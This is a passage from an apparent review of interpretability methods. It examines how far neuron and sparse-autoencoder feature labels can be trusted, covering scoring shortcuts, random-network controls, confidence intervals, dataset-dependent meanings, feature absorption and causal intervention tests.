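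The rule had an advantage in this comparison because Chen gave it n, which the scorers didn't have. A version without n answers "yes" to any passage with fewer marks than the highest count in the run. It scored 0.902 on another 500 features, compared with 0.844 for the scorers. The results from 27 runs on Gemma features don't show which does better. Chen also had to reconstruct the marks from the stored activations and the public code, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them.

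These results don't prove that the scorers relied on the number of marks. To check, Chen gave the non-activating passages the same patterns of marks as the activating ones. The counting rule dropped to 0.499, no better than guessing. One of the two scorers, a local copy of Llama 3.1 70B, stayed at about 0.86, so it was evidently not using the count.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other scorer, may have used the position of the marks to judge passages. Neuronpedia centers most of these passages on the highest activation, so activating passages usually have a mark on the middle token. Gemini accepted activating passages without that mark 24 percentage points less often than those with it. Llama accepted them only 4 points less often, which suggests that Gemini's gap isn't simply due to those passages being harder to judge.

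Simulation tests contain similar giveaways. The stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91 percent of the activating ones the highest activation falls on the ninth token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations. In OpenAI's 2023 data, the five passages that activate a neuron most come first in each file. Predicting 1 throughout those five and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions from the labels reached 0.160. GPT-4 didn't have the file order, so it couldn't have used it. But the comparison shows that a predictor can outscore GPT-4 by identifying the right passages without identifying which words in them activate the neuron.

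Chen tested whether a scorer uses the label at all by cutting new passages at random points and testing each feature with its own label and with a shuffled one. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The average correlation between its predictions and the real activations was 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with a shuffled one, so these labels carry information. Chen proposes, as a general standard, that a score is evidence for a label only if it beats every label-free rule on the same passages and the score from a shuffled label does not.

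Chen does not show that any published ranking of features or SAEs is wrong. On 49 features, Jev's scores on the stored passages and on the new ones gave similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is only mild reassurance, because Chen's test for distorted rankings also found no distortion when Chen planted a cue on purpose. The problem is clearer for the scores themselves. A fuzzing score of 60 or 80 percent means little without knowing what a label-free rule scores on the same passages.

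### Networks that have learned nothing

A label can also be correct without revealing anything about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on the activations of versions of these models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

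In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. They lagged further behind in smaller models.

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, but it still starts from the same numbers each time a given word appears, and an SAE can detect this repetition. One feature in an untrained Pythia model was active on the word "papers", and its label correctly mentioned that word. As a control, Heap and colleagues used new random numbers for every occurrence of a token, and the labels then scored close to chance.

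Someone could use that feature to find the word "papers" in a text, but its high score doesn't show that training gave the network a concept of papers. Features of the random networks tended to respond to one token or a few. The trained networks also had features that responded to many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. An average score hides this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

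In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues kept the network trained and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE's encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the direction each feature adds to the rebuilt activations. The version that scored 0.87, close to the 0.90 of fully trained SAEs, had decoder directions that were constrained to stay near their random starting points (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8).

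This near tie is less damaging than it sounds because training could still adjust the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, and the label describes exactly that. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. The untrained SAE in Paulo and colleagues' study also scored low, with a median detection score of 54 percent. Some learning seems necessary for most features to score high, though a sizeable minority can score high without it.

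The same researchers also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and checked how many of them four types of SAE would find. Three types found only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth found 43 percent. An accurate label may therefore describe a feature that doesn't correspond to any direction the network uses.

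### One label for many features

Many features may share a label that is true of each of them. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann counted the labels that experts wrote by hand for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other feature.

The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" are spread over 18 layers. According to the experts' notes, one is active in algebra and another in scientific writing, while others predict words such as "are" and "were". The features are distinct, but McCann doesn't show that they are unrelated, and it may be useful for a network to represent plural nouns more than once.

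Singling out one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2).

This matters most when people draw conclusions from an inactive feature. Even if one "plural nouns" feature is inactive, any of the other 100 may be active.

McCann suggests a quick correction that divides a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009. That seems too large a penalty for a true description, and anyone could avoid it by rewording each label slightly. McCann also proposes testing whether a label distinguishes a feature from its closest neighbours, which avoids both problems. A label that fits the feature and its neighbour equally well would score about 50 percent on this test. McCann expects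 machine-written labels to overlap even more than expert-written ones but did not test them.

### Twelve out of twenty

Suppose a neuron is active on 12 of 20 buffet images. Its measured sensitivity is 60 percent, but another 20 images could easily have given 50 or 70. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. For 12 out of 20, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives 39 to 78 percent.

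| Result | Measured rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| 600 of 1,000 | 60% | 57% to 63% |

Twelve correct answers out of 20 are also poor evidence that a scorer does better than guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time.

Neuronpedia's fuzzing runs include only five non-activating passages, so one wrong answer on any of them lowers the balanced accuracy by 10 percentage points. Averages over hundreds of features are much more precise, but they don't measure how well the label fits any one feature.

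The interval also accounts only for random sampling error. If the images come from an unusual source, or if some of them show no buffet, the true rate may lie well outside the interval.

### Picking the best of many labels

Luck can raise a measured rate more when researchers try many labels and keep the best. Network Dissection, for example, had 1,197 candidate labels. If each of that many labels agreed with a neuron on exactly half of all images, and their errors were independent, there would be nearly an 80 percent chance that at least one would agree on 17 or more of 20 test images. The researcher would then report a rate of at least 85 percent for that label.

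Choosing among many units has the same effect. Korznikov and colleagues searched SAEs with 73,728 features for the one that best identified a given concept, such as a text's language or topic. At one setting, the best features had an average accuracy of 0.70 both in a fully trained SAE and in one with a random decoder. With a random encoder, the average was still 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. They conclude that among so many features, some will match a concept by chance.

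Yan and colleagues provide a way to calculate how many examples it takes to guard against such luck. Their error limit for a single label comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far an average can stray from its true value. With k candidate labels, they allow each only 1/k of the total risk, so that the chance of a large error in any of them stays within the limit. Solving for the number of relevant examples m gives

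m = ln(2k / δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. For one label, an error of at most 0.10 and a risk of 5 percent, m = ln(40) / 0.02, or about 184. For 1,197 labels, m = ln(47,880) / 0.02, or about 540.

| Candidate labels | Relevant examples for an error within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 740 |
| 1,197 | 540 | 2,160 |
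| 20,000 | 680 | 2,720 |

Adding labels costs little, because k appears inside a logarithm. Halving the error costs four times as many examples.

Relevant examples can be slow to collect. If one image in 1,000 shows a buffet, finding the 184 buffets needed to estimate sensitivity takes about 184,000 random images. If a unit is active on 5 percent of images, finding the 184 activating images needed to estimate positive predictive value takes only about 3,700.

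The formula is conservative because it must hold for any true rate. When the rate is near 60 percent, an ordinary confidence interval for a single label reaches ±10 points with about 92 examples. But when labels are compared, the errors in two labels' measured rates can add up, so with 540 examples the chosen label may still be 20 points worse than the best one. Keeping that gap within 10 points requires the 2,160 examples given in the table.

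Choosing the label on one set of images and measuring its rate on another requires fewer examples. The label wasn't chosen using the second set, so 184 relevant examples are enough there, however many labels were considered.

#### Would the same label win again?

Yan and colleagues use their resampling procedure, known as the bootstrap, to measure how much the choice of label depends on luck. Each of the 100 resampled versions of the probing dataset is as large as the original, but some images appear several times and others not at all. The researchers tried this with two labelling methods on three image networks:

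| Network | Method | How often the favourite label won | Labels needed to cover 90 percent of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79% | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91% | 1.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51% | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 28% | 7.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 54% | 5.6 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, even Network Dissection's most frequent label for a neuron appeared in fewer than half of the 100 versions. A single published label would not show this, so the method returns a set of plausible labels instead.

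The size of the probing dataset can also change a neuron's label. Across four sizes between 100 and 50,000 images, CLIP-Dissect labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "signage" twice, "merchandising" once and "slogan" once. These labels are related, and a set of labels could include all three.

The set covers at least 95 of the 100 choices, but this doesn't mean it has a 95 percent chance of containing the right label. The guarantee that Yan and colleagues prove assumes that the right label is among the candidates and that its true score is higher than every other candidate's by a clear margin. By their formula, with 500 relevant inputs and 1,000 candidates, that margin would have to be about 21 points for the guarantee to reach 95 percent. The scores of similar labels such as "slogan" and "signage" probably don't differ by that much.

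A label can also be stable but wrong. Network Dissection was most stable on ViT-B/16, yet in Oikarinen and colleagues' test, its labels for neurons in that type of network had an average correlation of only 0.03 with the activations. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared the activations differently. But a method with an unsuitable vocabulary may well give the same poor label every time.

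### When the dataset changes the meaning

Every bootstrap sample comes from the same collection of images, so the method can't show how the result would change with a different collection. For language, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that a neuron's apparent meaning could change completely from one text dataset to another.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" examines the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google, using 624,712 sentences from four sources. For neuron 221, the most activating sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of passages from Wikipedia, the most activating sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters handling objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had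 seen only one of these sources would have had a clear and convincing label that did not fit the other two.

To see how common this was, the researchers showed people sets of ten sentences, each set from a single source, and asked whether the sentences shared a pattern. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were highly activating or random.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
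|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activations of a random mixture of neurons | 33 | 82% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Random mixtures of neurons looked just as meaningful as single neurons, so a shared theme among a neuron's top sentences was no evidence that it had specialised in that theme. In AlexNet, by contrast, random mixtures of units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves. The annotators also explain part of this, since some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

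Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to how BERT arranges sentences. Each sentence can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its activations. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, and sentences from each source fill their own region. A neuron corresponds to one direction in this space. The points furthest along any direction, even a random one, often come from the same small cluster and so share a subject. In a different source, the furthest points belong to a different cluster.

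Some of what they found was real. They sorted each source's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single source, 23 to 30 percent of word-neuron pairs showed this pattern, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed it in all four sources. Most of the links were therefore specific to one source, but this is still far more than chance would produce across four sources.

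A test on new sentences from the same source wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the label "questions about songs" could have done well on new Quora questions and still failed on Wikipedia. A label needs testing on text from a different source, or on a mixture as broad as the text people will apply it to.

The study covers only a few neurons in one model from 2018, and the effect may be weaker elsewhere. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next word are less vulnerable to the illusion, because they should promote that word in any context. Its top prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

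More recent work shows that the data still affect scores, as with the buffet neuron on ADE20K and the SAE features that van der Ben and colleagues rescored on different texts. The way researchers prepare the text also matters. Chen tested 43 GPT-2 features on the same activating words in passages of different lengths, and Jev's average correlation was 0.084 higher with 17-token passages than with 64-token ones. Omitting a single token had a larger effect. Neuronpedia's activations for GPT-2 include a special token at the start of each passage. When Chen recalculated the activations without it, their median correlation with Neuronpedia's was only 0.08, compared with 0.98 when it was included. Researchers who overlooked the token would be testing the labels against activations almost unrelated to Neuronpedia's.

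SAE features may not be stable across training runs. McCann cites studies in which SAEs trained in nominally the same way learned different features, so a feature labeled in one SAE might not appear in another. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that finding the same feature repeatedly doesn't show that its label is right.

### Controls for a reported rate

Five controls deal with most of these problems:

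| Control | How to apply it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled label | Repeat the test with labels that belong to other units | The score doesn't depend on the label |
| Label-free rule | Score the same items using only mark counts, positions or file order | The way the test was built gives away the answers |
| Random network | Apply the whole procedure to a network with random weights | The label describes the input or the method and not something the network has learned |
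| Held-out data | Choose the label on one dataset and test it on another, preferably from a different source | The label won by luck or works on only one kind of data |
| Interval | Report the number of relevant examples and the range of rates that fit the result | The sample is too small to support the conclusion |

Not every rate needs all five. A label-free rule matters mainly when a language model does the scoring. A random network is useful for claims about what training produced, but someone who only wants a working buffet detector can do without it. For SAE features, it also makes sense to randomise the SAE separately because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, random SAE parts and random networks test for different sources of apparent meaning.

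With these controls, a report might replace "the neuron detects buffets 60 percent of the time" with "The neuron was active on 120 of 200 buffet images from a collection that we had not used to choose the label (95 percent interval 53 to 67 percent), and on 8 percent of images for shuffled labels." If the neuron were active on 55 percent of images for shuffled labels, its sensitivity would still be 60 percent, but the label "buffet" would explain almost none of that rate.

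## Why do units and concepts agree only in part?

Suppose a neuron is active on 60 percent of buffet images, and the result holds up under every control. The neuron still misses the other 40 percent. The label may be wrong, the neuron may have no simple meaning, or the test may have misjudged a good match. A better label or test might close the gap, but not if the neuron has no simple meaning.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, considered these three causes when their own labels scored low. They used SigLIP to estimate how likely each picture was to show the concepts in a label, then correlated the estimates with the neuron's activations. For ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.38. When they used CLIP instead of SigLIP, the same labels for the same neurons averaged 0.30, so the choice of scoring model alone can change the result considerably.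 High scores are possible on this test, since a few neurons in a vision transformer had correlations above 0.9. Oikarinen and Weng believe that much of the shortfall comes from neurons that have no simple explanation.

### When the label is at fault

A label can be too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in a language model that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Texts about belts in general don't activate it.

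Other labels are too narrow. GPT-4 labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues tested it on pairs of sentences that differed in a single adjective, such as "a negligible impact" and "a drastic impact" on the economy. The neuron was about as active for large changes as for small ones, so "size of a change" would probably be a better label. They inspected 100 labels for neurons that were also active on something the label didn't cover, and at least six of those labels named only one of two opposites that activated the neuron.

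Context can matter as much as the word itself. The "days of the week" neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it missed days only when they did not follow "on". The label therefore covers some words that don't activate the neuron and omits some that do, although the neuron follows a fairly clear pattern.

If researchers choose labels from a fixed list, the right label may be missing. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found an image neuron whose best description was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, but the probing dataset had no label for rails.

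### Several meanings and weak activations

In most of the errors that Huang and colleagues inspected, the neuron was active on things that were unrelated to the label but still formed a coherent concept. One would expect this of polysemantic neurons.

A neuron can also respond to different concepts at different strengths. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50 activates most strongly for pictures of snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and less strongly for dogs and similar animals. Methods that use only the top pictures give it a label about snow. That label looks accurate if the test uses a high threshold, which excludes the dogs, but with a lower threshold the dogs count as errors.

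Oikarinen and Weng measured how much these lower activations matter. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) on each picture. They then ranked the pictures by the neuron's activation:

| Pictures included, starting with the highest activation | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
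| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The pictures that activate the neuron most strongly matter more than average ones, but they are so few that a perfect description of the top 0.2 percent would leave out 98.5 percent of the neuron's effect. This figure may exaggerate the importance of weak activations, because setting a neuron to zero also removes its usual background level, which can disturb the network even on pictures that contain nothing the neuron responds to.

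### Telling a bad label from an unclear unit

FADE is a set of tests to find out why a label doesn't match a unit in a language model. Three of its scores compare the label with the unit's activations, and a fourth measures the unit's effect on the model's output. In most of the experiments, GPT-4o mini wrote and rated the texts.

- **Clarity** measures whether texts written from the label activate the unit more strongly than random texts do.
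- **Responsiveness** uses natural texts, some with high activations and some with lower ones. It measures whether those that contain the concept activate the unit more strongly.
- **Purity** uses the same texts and measures whether the strongest activations occur only with the concept. It averages the positive predictive value over many thresholds.

Clarity and responsiveness are rescaled versions of AUC on which guessing scores 0, so a score of 0.60 corresponds to an AUC of 0.80.

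The "belt" label had low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. Texts written from the label did not activate the feature, but the natural texts that activated it contained the word "belt". This suggests that the feature is consistent and the label is imprecise. Another feature's label captured its main concept, but its purity was low because unrelated concepts also activated the feature strongly. A third feature responded to the word "each" and to many unrelated words, and scored lower on both clarity and purity.

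Low purity can result from a label that is much too broad, as well as from the unit itself. Puri and colleagues allow a label to list several unrelated concepts, so a polysemantic unit can score well if its label covers them all. Whether we attribute low purity to the label or the unit therefore depends partly on how long a label we accept.

A more direct approach is to keep the units the same and change only the labels. Puri and colleagues compared their own labels for Gemma 2 2B with those on Neuronpedia:

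| Units | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| SAE with 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

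The new labels raised every score for both SAEs, so the old labels caused at least part of the mismatch. The size of the improvement is less certain, because Puri and colleagues had used FADE to refine their labelling instructions. SAE features had higher purity than neurons but lower clarity. Puri and colleagues think this is because features have narrower meanings, which are harder to describe precisely.

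Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate an SAE feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured how many of those activated the feature. In one SAE with about a million features, they examined 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an ordinary test of interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the similar texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

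Human raters compared some of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature with the original examples, to check that they were similar. They judged 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of texts that did activate the feature. When a text is indistinguishable from the originals but doesn't activate the feature, the mismatch comes from the feature, and rewording the label won't help.

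Most features did much better. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. When He and colleagues had a language model write texts from labels instead of examples, only 27 to 58 percent of the texts activated the feature. The comparison is rough because the two teams tested different features, and Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed more context. These exclusions removed 79 percent of features in the largest SAEs. Still, the comparison suggests that for many common features, the mismatch comes more from the label than from the feature. In preliminary experiments, Tian and colleagues found that adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

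### Labels that combine several concepts

Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection to labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They tested these labels on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises places. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept per label to 0.099 with up to ten.

An IoU of 0.099 is still very low (equivalent to an F1 of 0.18), but the longer labels can be informative even when they fit poorly. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept label lists sports pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and similar places, and excludes football fields. Its IoU is only 0.17, but a reader can see from it that the unit responds to sports fields in general.

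Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units and judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 percent were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. Polysemantic units therefore can't be the only reason for the low scores. Another reason is that the vocabulary lacks some concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) addresses this by using models that can outline concepts nobody has marked in the dataset. In one of its tests, the average IoU was 0.18 to 0.19.

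*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) applies a similar approach to language models, giving each unit several separate descriptions. One GPT-2 XL unit has three, which cover quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles ("a" and "an").

Oikarinen and Weng gave each concept a weight instead of joining concepts with logical operators. The label then predicts an activation for every picture:

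predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that the picture shows the concept. The method doesn't require a threshold, so weak activations count too. For neuron 136, the label can include both snow and dogs. The method adds a concept to the label only if doing so raises the correlation by more than 0.02.

On ResNet-50, these labels averaged 4.7 concepts each and reached the correlation of 0.38 mentioned above. CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection, which use one concept per label, reached 0.19 and 0.12. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only 14 percent of the variance in activations. Oikarinen and Weng also found that replacing the neurons' real activations with the ones their labels predicted disturbed the network's loss only 7 percent less than using each neuron's average activation for every picture.

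### Features that skip part of their concept

Researchers turned to SAE features partly to avoid such lists, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that a feature can also miss some examples of the concept it seems to detect. They tested SAE features in Gemma 2 2B on a concept that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S and had an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short". A different feature, which responds to various spellings of "short", was active instead and also encoded the fact that the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

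The penalty that keeps most SAE features inactive can explain why a feature matches a concept only in part. Suppose the network represents "short" by adding two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction has to activate both at 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can produce the same sum by itself with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is smaller, so training favours leaving the "starts with S" feature inactive on "short".

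Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with a general concept present in 25 percent of inputs and a specific one present in 5 percent. When the two occurred independently, the SAE found both correctly. When the specific concept occurred only with the general one, the general concept's feature was inactive on every input that contained both. Its sensitivity was therefore 80 percent, even though the general concept was clearly defined in the simulated data.

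Researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those that allowed fewer to be active at once. A label such as "starts with S, except for 'short'" would describe a feature with one exception, but a real feature may have many exceptions that follow no obvious rule.

Matryoshka SAEs are one attempted solution. The first part of their feature list has to rebuild the network's activations on its own, which encourages it to keep general concepts intact. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), they are an exception to the rule that absorption gets worse as SAEs grow. But *C2R* (2026), which proposes a different solution, states that they rebuild the activations less accurately. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as the number of features increased,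 even in Matryoshka SAEs.

### Do groups of units match better?

Information about a concept may be spread over many units, in which case no single unit can match it well. To test this, Huang and colleagues combined the activations of GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels were similar in meaning. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each neuron a weight, to predict from those activations whether the concept was present. For comparison, they trained probes on randomly chosen neurons from the same layer:

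| Number of neurons | F1, neurons chosen by label | F1, random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

The increase from 0.60 to 0.73 is weak evidence that similar labels identify neurons that work together, because 16 random neurons do almost as well. The probe learns from examples which combination of activations indicates the concept, so it doesn't need accurate neuron labels. Labels help when choosing one neuron but make little difference when choosing 16. Huang and colleagues think the difference shrinks because the first few neurons chosen by label already include most of the relevant ones. The random groups' high score also suggests that much of the information is spread widely through the layer.

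#### Two weak units as joint evidence

In principle, a few imperfect units can identify a concept very reliably. For example, when the simulated unit from the earlier 2-by-2 table is active, the probability of the concept rises from 5 to 60 percent. Among 10,000 inputs, 500 contain the concept, and the unit is active on 300 of them (60 percent) and on 200 of the other 9,500 (2.1 percent).

If a second unit has the same rates and makes its errors independently of the first, both are active on 500 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 180 inputs with the concept, and on 9,500 × 0.021 × 0.021, or about 4, without it. When both are active, the probability that the concept is present is therefore 180 / 184, or about 98 percent. But the pair detects only 36 percent of the inputs that contain the concept.

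The result depends heavily on the two units' errors being independent. Suppose the second unit is also active in half of the cases where the first is active by mistake. There are then 100 false alarms instead of 4, and the probability of the concept is 180 / 280, or 64 percent, so the second unit adds almost nothing.

Units in the same network rarely make independent errors, because they receive input from the same earlier layers and may respond to the same misleading details. Two buffet neurons, for example, might both be active on a table set for a wedding. Dalal and colleagues combined skyscraper neurons whose errors also overlapped. Anyone who combines units therefore needs to measure how often they are wrong together.

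Requiring all units to be active can also be the wrong rule. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A probe that used both features detected the letter much better than a probe that used only one. Since the two features respond to different words, the letter should count as present if either is active.

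### The cost of longer labels

A longer label usually fits better, but part of the improvement comes from how the search works. If it chooses labels by their IoU and can add concepts freely, the IoU of the best label cannot fall. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, therefore compared labels using a second score, detection accuracy. Among the images that contain what the label describes, this is the share in which the unit's marked area overlaps it.

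Three-concept labels had a higher IoU than one-concept labels for 99.8 percent of the 512 units of ResNet-18, but a higher detection accuracy for only 43 percent. As the maximum length increased to ten concepts, IoU generally rose and detection accuracy generally fell. The short labels weren't necessarily better, because detection accuracy is a form of sensitivity and so favours narrow labels. Each concept added with OR brings in more images that the unit might miss.

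Long labels are also harder to use. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divide a neuron's activations into ranges and write a separate logical formula for each. This covers more of what the neuron does than a description of its highest activations, but Oikarinen and Weng point out that each neuron's explanation then contains 15 concepts, which interact in complicated ways.

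A combined label can get a high score without explaining what the neuron does. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. For one neuron, whose function they marked as "unclear", they found a formula with an IoU of 0.59. It requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly all pairs of sentences meet these conditions, so any neuron active on about 59 percent of pairs would get a similar score, whatever it responded to.

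## Does the network use the concept that the unit tracks?

A neuron could match the label "buffet" perfectly, activating on every buffet image and no others, without influencing later layers or the network's answers. Agreement scores measure whether information about a concept is present in a unit. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the unit's activation and see whether the output changes.

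### Two conditions for representing a concept

Freiesleben sets two conditions for representing a concept, which cover both whether a part of the network tracks the concept and whether the network uses it. The first is coactivation, meaning the part is active when the concept is present. The second is functional role, meaning that removing or altering the part changes how the concept affects the prediction. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems without it. Freiesleben adds that most representation is only approximate.

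He argues against a widespread view that networks store human concepts in individual units, and considers Olah and colleagues perhaps its strongest proponents. After examining many image neurons, Olah's team concluded in 2020 that single units store separate concepts and that the calculations between units amount to reasoning with those concepts. The Network Dissection team also expects networks to break down into hierarchies of concepts, from colours up to whole scenes. Räz, who reviewed these methods in 2023, finds the evidence compelling but wants researchers to combine more kinds of test.

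Freiesleben replies that most of this evidence concerns only the first condition. A picture of what activates a unit doesn't show what would happen without that unit. When the Network Dissection team removed units in a 2018 study, overall accuracy hardly changed, but performance on individual classes fell by about 8 percent on average, and by 50 percent in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that ResNet would recognise airplanes almost as well without any of its 37 airplane units. This doesn't follow, because the 2018 study removed units one at a time. If 37 units carry similar information, losing one should do little harm even if the network depends on the group.

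### Copying an activation from one prompt into another

Removing a unit can show that it matters, but not that it matters in the way its label predicts. Huang and colleagues therefore used a stricter test called an interchange intervention. They explain it with the prompt "The year after Y is" and a neuron labelled "years":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
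2. Run the model on "The year after 2023 is", which it normally completes with "2024".
3. During this second run, replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one and leave everything else alone.
4. Check the answer. If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should now answer "2001".

The success rate is the share of prompt pairs in which the answer changes as predicted.

The tests on GPT-2 XL covered six concepts (numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time and plurals), with two tasks for each. One prompt was "The capital of Canada is", and another required converting miles to kilometres. Huang and colleagues checked that the model could do each task, then tested 256 pairs of prompts per task. They also replaced the activations of groups of neurons, from 1 percent of a layer to all of it. They chose the groups by GPT-4's scores for labels about the concept,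 by how closely the neurons' measured activations tracked the concept, or at random.

Replacing a single neuron's activation did not change the answer as predicted on any task tested. On most tasks, groups of neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels did about as well as random groups, so the labels were little help in deciding which neurons to edit. Groups chosen by labels about numbers did better than random groups, but far worse than groups chosen by measured activations.

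The groups chosen by measured activations succeeded, which suggests that agreement can help find neurons that matter. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80 percent of the layer's effect. But 20 percent of a layer is about 1,280 neurons, and the result doesn't show which of them the model needs. Part of these groups' advantage may come from the test itself. Copying an activation can only have an effect if the activation differs between the two prompts, and a difference is more likely in neurons that track the concept.

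### What if other neurons carry the same information?

Changing a single neuron may have no effect on a network's output because other neurons carry the same information. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two units always have the same activation and the output depends only on the second. The first unit predicts the output perfectly, but changing that unit doesn't affect it.

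Comparing this network with three others shows why the objection is a serious one. Suppose that in all four, both units have an activation of 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent:

| The output equals | Concept present, unit 1 switched off | Concept present, both switched off | Concept absent, unit 1 switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | falls to 0 | falls to 0 | rises to 1 |
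| unit 2 | stays at 1 | falls to 0 | stays at 0 |
| the average of the two | falls to 0.5 | falls to 0 | rises to 0.5 |
| the larger of the two | stays at 1 | falls to 0 | rises to 1 |

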